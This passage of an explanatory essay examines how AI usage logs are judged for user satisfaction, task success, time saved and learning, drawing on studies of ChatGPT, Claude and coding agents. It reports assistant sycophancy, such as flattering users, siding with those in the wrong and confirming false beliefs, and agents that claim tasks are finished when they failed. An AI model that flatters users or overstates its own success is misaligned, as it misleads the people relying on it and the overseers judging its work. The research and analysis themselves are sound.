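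The check against human readers is less encouraging. One of the study's authors writes in the newsletter forklightning that the team compared its classifiers with human labels on WildChat. A commentary on the Thoughtful Technologist website, also headed *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the sample was 149 conversations and that agreement among the human labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for interaction quality, little better than chance. Kappa may understate agreement here if one label dominated, but if readers can't agree on which answers were good, their labels are a weak standard for judging the classifier.

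WildChat is also a poor match for ordinary ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven. A sample of 149 WildChat conversations probably contains very few in which people express feelings, the category with the highest ratio of good to bad interactions.

Random errors by the classifier would tend to make the ratio of good to bad answers look more alike across uses. Suppose it mislabels one in ten good answers as bad and one in ten bad answers as good. A true ratio of seven to one would then appear as four to one, while a true ratio of two to one would appear as 1.7 to one. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the reported gap, but errors that are more common for some uses than others could.

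### Predicting what individual users would say

A more direct test is to compare predictions with users' own ratings. Chen and colleagues could do this in their trials of a coding agent because the interface invited users to give one to five stars whenever the agent stopped working. Users rated 1,747 of some 36,000 sessions (about 5%), with an average of 4.07 stars.

The researchers gave three language models the full record of each session, including the agent's actions, and asked them to predict the rating. They also trained simpler statistical models on 15 features of each session.

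| Predictor | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical model (random forest) | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Claude 4 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| o3 | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.05 |

The language models tended to predict ratings that were too low, and o3 seldom predicted five stars. Raising all their scores would reduce the average error but would not help them tell satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, and 0.29 for about 8%. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

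Chen and colleagues report that combining the statistical model's predictions with the human ratings made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29 between the predictions and the ratings. With a correlation of r, combining the two can shrink an interval to no less than √(1 − r²) of its original width. For r = 0.29, the interval would be at most about 4% narrower, and a 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on some of the same rated sessions and so fitted them better than it would fit new ones.

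The discrepancy affects at least one conclusion. With human ratings alone, the interval for the difference in satisfaction between two Claude models ran from −4% to 12%, so there might have been no difference. With the predictions added, it ran from 2% to 8%, which excludes zero.

Satisfaction is hard to predict partly because people want different things and use rating scales differently. One person might give three stars to a draft that another would give five. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, studied this with 90 people who used an assistant in Chinese to plan meals, gifts, trips or a course of study. The participants rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5, giving 6,474 ratings to predict.

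Qwen3-8B, a small language model, predicted each rating from the conversation up to and including the reply, without the user's reaction. With no other information about the user, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the prompt. The researchers then added a profile of the user and a summary of how that person had rated replies on other kinds of task, including what separated their 3s from their 4s. They also adjusted the predictions to match the user's usual spread of scores, and the correlation rose to 0.36.

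Copying the score the same user gave a similar earlier reply did almost as well, at 0.33, without judging the new reply's quality. Much of what can be predicted about a rating therefore seems to come from the rater's habits. Copying was worse at finding dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.24 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the model with the user summary. Even at 0.37, the model missed many dissatisfied turns, raised many false alarms, or both.

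Replacing Qwen3-8B with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini raised the correlation to 0.42 in a test with 20 of the users, a smaller gain than personal history produced. The participants were disproportionately students and all the tasks involved planning, so the figures may not apply to conversations like Karin's. To get the improvement from personal history, a company would need to keep a record of each user's past verdicts, which most users never give.

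### Who gives ratings, and what silence means

In the coding trials, people who gave ratings wrote more than those who didn't, and few of them rated more than one session. Lin and colleagues trained lightweight classifiers to detect gratitude and negative feedback in Copilot users' messages, and compared a week of results with thumbs ratings. Positive feedback came more through the thumbs buttons and negative feedback more through users' own words, so counting only thumbs would make users look more satisfied than counting both.

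Estimates based on users' messages miss people who express no opinion, whether they leave satisfied or give up. Classifiers differ in how they treat conversations that end this way, which affects the satisfaction estimate.

The rubric in *BoRP* (2026), another method for scoring conversations, reserves its top score of 5 for explicit praise. Users who show through their behaviour that they accept an answer, for example by asking a related question, get 4, and users who express neither approval nor disapproval get 3. SPUR may penalise silence, because its Copilot rubric lists a sudden end as a sign of dissatisfaction. If Karin left without her closing message, she would lose the 15 points for gratitude and praise, and GPT-4 might deduct another 4 for the sudden end. With both losses, her score would fall from 12 to −7, even though she would have the same draft to send to Paul.

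The ChatGPT classifier can't rate the last answer in a conversation, because the rating depends on the user's next message. That answer may be the most informative, since it either gave the user what they needed or made them quit.

A ratio of good to bad answers also leaves out the answers that received neither label. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are labelled good, 20 bad and 900 unknown. The ratio is 4:1, but anywhere from 8% to 98% of the answers could have satisfied users. The ratio can also rise even if the answers don't improve. If a service had 80 good and 40 bad labels, and half of the users who complained began to leave silently instead, the ratio would rise from 2:1 to 4:1.

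Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features and found them similar. This is only limited reassurance, because those features predict ratings poorly, and the two groups could match on all of them and still differ in satisfaction. Their method of combining human and machine labels can't remove the bias such a difference would cause, because users chose whether to rate.

Besides asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, a company could contact some of those who leave without replying. It could also check whether these users return soon with the same request, which would suggest they had given up the first time.

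## When people approve of conversations that may not serve them

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would only measure approval at the time, as a thumbs-up does. Karin may love the draft message this evening and wish next month that she had never sent it. Endorsement on reflection is the judgment a user would give later, after thinking it over and seeing how things turned out. It is usually better evidence of user benefit, because benefit depends on a person's considered standards.

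The two verdicts agree when users can check the answer themselves. If Karin asks for a shorter message, she can see at once whether she got one. They are more likely to differ in four situations:

- **Flattery.** The assistant says Paul was entirely in the wrong, and Karin is pleased, although it has heard only her side.
- **False confidence.** It tells her that Paul is jealous of her, which it can't know.
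- **Delegated decisions.** It decides what she should say and writes it, and she sends the message without asking herself whether she means it.
- **Harm noticed late or never.** Paul grows distant, and Karin never connects this with the message.

If Karin never notices the harm, she will still approve a month later, so even a follow-up survey would miss it.

In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 18% of conversations where users pushed back against Claude, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. Someone who objects to an unwelcome answer may therefore get a more agreeable one and leave satisfied.

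### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such situations in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They define values as lasting principles, not passing preferences.

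A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that of a patient seeing a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest.

The researchers rated three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

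| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the user may form false beliefs | Claude lets a minor factual error pass | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion: the user hands over moral judgements | The user occasionally asks Claude's opinion on values | The user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
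| Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user asks for input on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. These are authority projection (treating Claude's judgement as superior to one's own), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (such as being in a crisis). With few exceptions, the more severe a factor was, the more often they found potential for disempowerment.

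Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for disempowerment potential. Where it rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their values, which the researchers call actualised disempowerment.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with under 1% in software development.

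The researchers found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. In one cluster of about 50 cases, which resembles Karin's situation, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a similar cluster of people who had adopted false beliefs, most said they still believed them rather than expressing regret. The researchers think their figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

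### How accurate the labels are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one severity level on 96%. Coming within one level is fairly easy. If the labels were spread evenly over the four levels, a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so 75% of the time. One-level errors can also matter a great deal, because confusing mild with moderate moves a conversation into or out of the group on which the study's main results depend.

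Fifty conversations are also far too few to show that false positives are rare enough to support a figure like 0.076%. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. They tested the labels for actualised disempowerment on only a handful of real examples, and found none for value judgements.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users have rated them, so the researchers used 563,612 rated conversations to study trends from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

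The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as coding failures became rarer, personal conversations may have made up a larger share of the conversations people rated.

Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were thumbs-up. The study's central result is that the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The researchers saw the same pattern across topics.

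Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs also scored above the baseline, while those with signs of actualised value judgement or action distortion scored well below it. Sharma and colleagues point out that these signs often include expressions of regret, whereas someone who adopts a false belief may not realise it. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that a user has noticed by the time they rate the conversation, but users may give a thumbs-up when they haven't noticed the harm.

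The researchers acknowledge that people chose whether to give a rating, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Their label definitions may also explain part of the gap. They count pushback from a user as a reason to lower the severity rating, and they instruct the screening model to exclude conversations in which users show healthy scepticism, for example by correcting Claude's errors. People who argue with an assistant are probably less satisfied with it. Excluding many of them from the flagged group would raise its approval rate even if users liked distorting answers no more than other answers.

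Timing may contribute too. The thumbs-up share of ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.6% in the last, while flagged conversations also became more common. If two-thirds of the flagged conversations came from the second half of the period, and users rated them the same as other conversations from the same months, their thumbs-up share would still be about one percentage point above the baseline for the whole period.

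### What a preference model chose

Developers often use preference models to train assistants, so the researchers tested whether one would favour disempowering answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting such an answer, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to elicit one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model chose the best reply from increasingly large samples of these, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether its choices supported disempowerment. The share of disempowering replies among its choices did not change much as the samples grew. It should have risen if the preference model favoured such replies and fallen if it disfavoured them.

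This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably disfavour them either. The test used artificial conversations chosen to be difficult, and the model used to judge the replies sometimes gave different judgements for replies with no apparent difference.

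### Experiments that measure both approval and outcomes

Experiments can provide the comparison that logs lack. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice at the UK AI Security Institute, participants who discussed a problem each talked to one of eight versions of GPT-4o. The versions differed in how strongly their instructions stressed safety, whether they gave specific advice, and whether they had personal information about the participant.

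At follow-up, about three-quarters of them said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o had flattered them more, but the trial did not vary flattery, so flattery may not have been the cause.

Participants also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large among people who had talked about hobbies, so it may not mean that the advice itself helped. On the well-being questionnaires, too, people who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, whichever kind of conversation they had had.

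People who follow advice may be more willing to change their lives, or more eager to tell researchers what they want to hear. Anyone who looked only at their favourable judgments would have concluded that talking through a problem helped, but results from the comparison group did not confirm this. The trial provides little evidence about bad advice, because a filter blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them.

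In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, their term for excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

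They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat. The table shows the estimated effect of getting the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

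| Measure | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the agreeable version more highly, and it made them more inclined to come back with similar questions. But it also made them less willing to apologise or put things right. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who got the agreeable version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

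Many participants called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair". Stanford University (2026) gives an example that helps explain why. A user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model attributed the pretence to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. The answer excuses the deception in neutral, academic language without ever saying that the user was right.

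These experiments show that agreement can raise approval and change people's intentions, but not that it leaves them worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. They had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. If Karin is right that the mistake in the client report wasn't hers, an assistant that made her more willing to apologise for it would not necessarily serve her better.

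### The case for trusting users' approval

People can have good reasons for letting another person, or an assistant, decide for them. In one test conversation written for the study by Sharma and colleagues, a user has a report due at five, has not eaten, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells the user to eat and go back to the report, but adds that they know their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The classifier labelled only the first reply as supporting disempowerment. The preference model gave the first reply a much higher score (0.838 against −0.139), and many tired, hungry people would probably prefer that reply too, both at the time and later.

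Labelling the first reply as a problem may therefore be paternalistic, because it replaces the user's idea of autonomy with the researchers'. The study's own principles support this objection. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant which substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it means well. An assistant that keeps returning a decision the user has deliberately delegated could be imposing its values in the same way.

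The researchers partly accept this. They write that deference is a problem only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with a person's values. They also say that an assistant should put immediate safety ahead of empowerment when a user is in acute crisis. But their classifier can't determine from one conversation whether a user who asks for a script has thought about the situation or has stopped trusting their own judgement.

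It is similarly hard to judge how much agreement is too much. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned the sycophancy study's methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

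Users' approval is also often well founded. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit overall, including for effectiveness and warmth. This suggests that people who like such advice are not just responding to flattery, although the experts judged the text of the advice and not its results. GPT-4o also ranked above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so even expert approval may not reliably show how sycophantic a model is.

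People don't accept everything an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of users mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Others told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford professional help. For them, deferring to an imperfect adviser may be better than having none.

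The paternalism objection is a good reason not to treat the share of flagged conversations as a rate of harm. It is weaker in the cases of regret, because those users themselves rejected what they had done. It also doesn't apply in the same way to false beliefs, since people can want to make their own choices and still want to know the truth.

A company could test the objection by randomly giving consenting users either a direct instruction or the same advice with the decision left to them. It would ask what they thought of the conversation immediately and again a month later, when it would also ask what had happened since. If people still preferred the direct instruction after a month, the classifier would seem wrong to flag deference for those decisions. If many changed their minds, their original approval was a poor guide to benefit. For advice that rests on factual claims, researchers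 would also need to check those claims, because people who still believe something false may remain grateful for the conversation that convinced them.

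## Judging from a transcript whether the task succeeded

A classifier can label a transcript by whether the task got done, which sounds more objective than labeling it by whether the user approved of the answer. However, a transcript often ends before anyone knows whether the task succeeded.

Suppose Karin asks an assistant for a short program that totals what each client owes from the invoice list her company exports every month. She runs the program on March's list, compares two totals with her own figures, and writes "works perfectly, thanks". In April, the list includes a refund for the first time. The program adds the refund instead of subtracting it, so a client's bill is too high.

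Whether the task succeeded depends on what success means.

| Version of success | Question | Karin's program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Does the program calculate the right totals? | Not when there is a refund |
| Request met | Did she get what she asked for? | It seemed so when she left |
| Purpose served | Did it help her bill clients correctly? | In March, but not in April |

A programmer could find the fault by reading the code or testing it on a list with a refund. But only events weeks after the conversation show whether the program served its purpose. A program can also succeed in one sense and fail in another. If Karin can't run it on her computer, it doesn't meet her request, even if the code is flawless. A faulty program still serves its purpose if no client ever gets a refund.

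Most task-success classifiers try to judge whether the assistant met the request. Tests of correctness can give different results. In the coding-agent trials, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of seven kinds of task.

### How a language model decides

A model that judges success has to work out what the user wanted, including any changes of mind, and then look for signs that they got it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the full instructions it used to judge programming sessions (METR, 2026). The judge, GPT-5, groups the user's messages into tasks and ignores any that the user abandoned. It counts a task as successful if the user says "looks good" or "thanks" and moves on, asks for something that builds on the work, or changes the subject without complaint. Signs of failure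 include "that's wrong" and requests to try again or undo the work.

Karin's program is a success under these rules. They also make task success partly a measure of satisfaction, since the judge relies on the user's reaction. METR found that the judge tended to rate a task as successful when the user quit without complaining. The judge also evaluated each session separately, so it missed cases where users later undid the work or opened a new session to retry a failed task.

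An agent's own claims can also mislead a judge, because agents often end by saying that everything is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a test for this. A judge assesses a customer-service agent from the full record of a session, and again without the agent's final message. If the verdict changes, the judge was relying on what the agent said in that message. A third version shows the judge only the user's requests, the agent's actions in other software and the results of those actions. A fourth keeps the full record but tells the judge to check specific points first, such as whether the actions matched the request.

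Judges may need to see more than the conversation. *GAUGE* (2026) tested agents on tasks for simulated users and had a panel of people rate satisfaction. The agents failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated at least 5 out of 7 and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave essentially no information about success.

A language model that could see whether the agent had resolved the task did better than one that saw neither the task nor the agent's actions. Of the conversations they accepted, 20.0% and 32.7% had failed, respectively, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. But when GPT-5.4 played the user instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the conversations that each judge accepted had failed (66.7% and 69.8%), so even a judge with access to the task can be badly wrong.

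### Success rates in Copilot and Claude logs

In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied which work activities people use Copilot for and how well it does them. GPT-4o mini labelled each conversation as complete, partially complete or not complete, and the researchers counted partial completion as failure.

The researchers already had thumbs ratings, but were concerned that how often people rate, and how critically, might depend on the task. If programmers are harder to please than people planning holidays, for example, ratings will make Copilot look worse at programming even if it completes the same share of tasks of each kind. A classifier avoids this problem because it labels conversations whether or not the user rated them. But its errors may also vary between tasks, especially if, like Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier, it mostly detects whether the user had a concrete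 task.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to judge its own success in a million conversations from Claude's consumer plans in November 2025. Claude judged 67% of them successful. The figure was 49% for a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Consumers can correct Claude and try again, but each API record contains only one request and one reply, so the judge also had no later message showing whether the reply worked.

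Appel and colleagues checked the classifier by comparing its labels with a person's ratings of a small set of consumer conversations that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. The classifier's labels matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. They claim only "directional accuracy", meaning that a group of conversations with a higher score probably did succeed more often, but the percentages are not exact.

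A comparison of success rates may even get the direction of the difference wrong when failures are easier to see in one group than in another. Claude judged 61% of software conversations successful, compared with 78% of those about managing everyday life. Appel and colleagues attribute lower success rates to harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in other logs, where language models failed to follow instructions more often when fixing or reorganising code than when answering requests for information.

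But, as with the quality labels for ChatGPT, failed code may just be easier to detect. Suppose software and everyday tasks both fail 40% of the time, and the judge detects 95% of the software failures but only 55% of the everyday ones. The measured success rates would be 62% and 78%, close to the published figures, even though the true rates are the same.

In the next edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) used the same label to compare experienced and newer users. Conversations were successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after further controls for factors such as country and model. Experienced users may have learned to get more from Claude, or people it served badly may have stopped using it. Experienced users might also state their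 goals more clearly, which would make success easier for the judge to recognise.

Claude also estimated that users could have done 88% of the tasks in the November sample without it. For those tasks, the benefit depends on whether Claude saved the user time or improved the result.

### Estimating time saved

The Microsoft researchers also asked their model whether Copilot had cut the time for a task by at least half, but did not use the answers. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is built on estimates of this kind. For 100,000 conversations, Claude answered two questions:

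- How many hours would a competent professional, with the necessary skills, background information and tools, need to do what the assistant did?
- How many minutes did the user spend, including time to read, think, type, review the output and do any directly relevant work outside the conversation?

The saving is then

time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

If Claude estimated that a professional would need 90 minutes to write Karin's program and that Karin spent 18, the time saving would be 80%. These figures are close to the study's averages. Estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

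The comparison with a professional may not suit the user. Karin can't program, so without the assistant she might have added up the invoices by hand in half an hour. She would then have saved 12 minutes that month rather than 72.

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's time estimates were stable. Rewording the question about professionals gave similar estimates in 1,800 conversations, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Anthropic then compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a system teams use to track their work.

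| Who estimated | Correlation of rankings | Correlation of times on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, even though it saw only a title and description of each. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This test supports estimates of how long software work takes without AI, but it didn't cover other kinds of work or the time users spent with Claude.

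The time a task takes with AI is hard to estimate because people often check and correct the work after leaving the chat. Claude is instructed to include relevant outside work but can only guess at it, and Anthropic says its figures leave out time spent refining the output elsewhere. If Karin spent another 30 minutes testing her program, the saving on the 90-minute task would fall from 80% to 47%. If she instead spent 72 minutes finding and fixing the refund error, there would be no saving. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that one found a loss of time. Many of those trials tested older models.

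Anthropic calculated that savings of this size could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, if the whole economy adopted current AI. When Appel and colleagues multiplied the savings by Claude's success rates, the figure fell to 1.2 points for consumer use and 1.0 for the API.

This correction may still be too small, because failed attempts also take time. With a 67% success rate, multiplying Karin's 72-minute saving by 0.67 gives an average of 48 minutes. But if a failure means spending 18 minutes with the assistant and then doing the whole task anyway, the average saving is 0.67 × 72 − 0.33 × 18, or about 42 minutes.

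METR applied a similar method to 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It divided the estimated time without AI by the time with AI, so an 80% time saving would be a factor of 5. The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, so it would miss a long stretch spent testing code without typing.

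The judge's estimates of time without AI were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and mostly higher. Staff, when asked, also reported smaller speedups from Claude Code than those estimated from the transcripts. Some of the work would not have been done without AI. In a check of eight pieces of work by one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore calls its time-savings factors a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain.

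Trials would be a better guide, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in another February update that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusal probably makes the measured benefit too low, since they may be the developers AI helps most. METR thinks AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its trial data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

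### Evidence that the work held up

Programming sessions can contain evidence of success besides the user's words. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions using a loose and a strict measure of success. For "judged success", a classifier labels each transcript by whether the person did what they set out to do. "Verified success" also requires at least one firm sign, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved set of code changes) that matches the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

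Among sessions that changed code, people in software occupations achieved at least partial success 89% of the time but verified success only 34% of the time. The true success rate could be anywhere in this range, because some working programs leave no firm evidence in the session and some that the judge accepted may not work. Verified success also depends partly on what users say. Anthropic suggests that managers may have had the highest rate partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

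Anthropic could check some of the classifier's labels against automatic records of activity. More than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. This confirms what kind of work people did, but not that the code was good. Anthropic says it can't see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

An employer could find out more by linking sessions to its own records, each of which has weaknesses.

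| Later evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The program does what the tests check | The tests may omit the case that fails, such as a refund |
| Code is still there after a month | Nobody has removed or replaced it | Nobody may be using it |
| A customer's support ticket stays closed | The customer has not reported the problem again | The customer may have given up |

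A session can be linked to later outcomes when it produces something identifiable, like a commit or a numbered ticket, and someone records what happens to it whether or not AI was involved. The user's employer could then compare AI-assisted work with similar work done without AI, which also breaks sometimes. The company that makes the assistant often sees only the session. It would need the employer's records and permission to match them to individual conversations, and this matching conflicts with some of the privacy protections companies apply to logs.

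METR found that, for one staff member, lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates of work done. This suggests that the estimates reflect real activity, but a large amount of code is not necessarily useful.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

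| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions people can install, rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one can't easily replace the other, so extra code is of little use without more human work.

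A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows the effect. Suppose code and human review matter equally and both start at 1:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

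The developers chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so because they were about to start a busy period of work. The researchers found no difference in trends between adopters and their matches before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and the number of releases is a poor measure of quality.

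These results are strong evidence against adding up the time saved in sessions and treating the total as a gain in finished work. They do not show that success labels or estimates of time saved are wrong for individual sessions. An agent can write exactly the code a developer wanted in a tenth of the time, and the code can then wait two weeks for a colleague to review it.

### Why personal advice is harder to check

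Karin's message to Paul has no equivalent of a test suite. A judge can compare the draft with her request, but nobody records whether colleagues make up. People can also disagree about what a good result would be. Karin may be glad she stood her ground, while a friend may think she should have let the matter drop.

A high success rate for personal conversations is weaker evidence that users benefited than the same rate for programming. In personal conversations, it mostly shows that the assistant gave the kind of answer the user asked for. In education, giving the requested answer may be the wrong goal, because a student can get a finished answer without learning anything.

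Companies can ask users about results that logs don't show. For the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Most reported gains in the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. But these answers describe AI's effect on people's work in general, so they can't show whether a particular session succeeded. Even a follow-up about one piece of personal advice would give a company only the user's own account, with no outside evidence, such as a failed test or a reopened ticket, to check it against.

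## Telling learning from answer-getting in student conversations

Students are a hard case for log classifiers, because an assistant can do the work that was meant to teach them. Suppose Karin is taking a statistics course, and for homework she has to find the probability of drawing two red balls in a row, without replacement, from a bag of three red balls and two blue ones. She pastes the question into the assistant, which multiplies 3/5 by 2/4 to get 3/10 and explains why the second fraction differs from the first. She writes "got it, thanks" and copies the answer. A week later, her exam has a similar question about cards, and she doesn't know where to start.

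Measures of tone, satisfaction and task success would all count this conversation as a good one. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a student produces with an assistant from what the student can do alone. If K₀ is unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ is unaided ability afterwards, then

learning = K₁ − K₀

A chat log contains the answer to the homework, but it doesn't show what the student knew before the conversation (K₀) or after it (K₁). Tests of K₁ should include unfamiliar problems and recall after a delay.

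### Sorting conversations by style

In April 2025, Anthropic published a report on how university students use Claude. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, Anthropic started with about a million conversations over 18 days from accounts with university email addresses, and kept 574,740 about academic work. It sorted these by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or produce something, such as an essay, and by whether the exchange was direct or collaborative. In a direct conversation, the student asks for a result and gets it with little back-and-forth.

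Each of the four resulting styles made up 23% to 29% of conversations, and about 47% of conversations were direct. But every style includes some conversations that could help a student learn and others that could replace learning.

| Style | Could help a student learn | Could take the place of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct problem solving | Asking what a concept means | Getting the answers to a multiple-choice test |
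| Direct output creation | Getting a study guide | Getting a finished essay |
| Collaborative problem solving | Working through a problem with hints | Having homework solved step by step |
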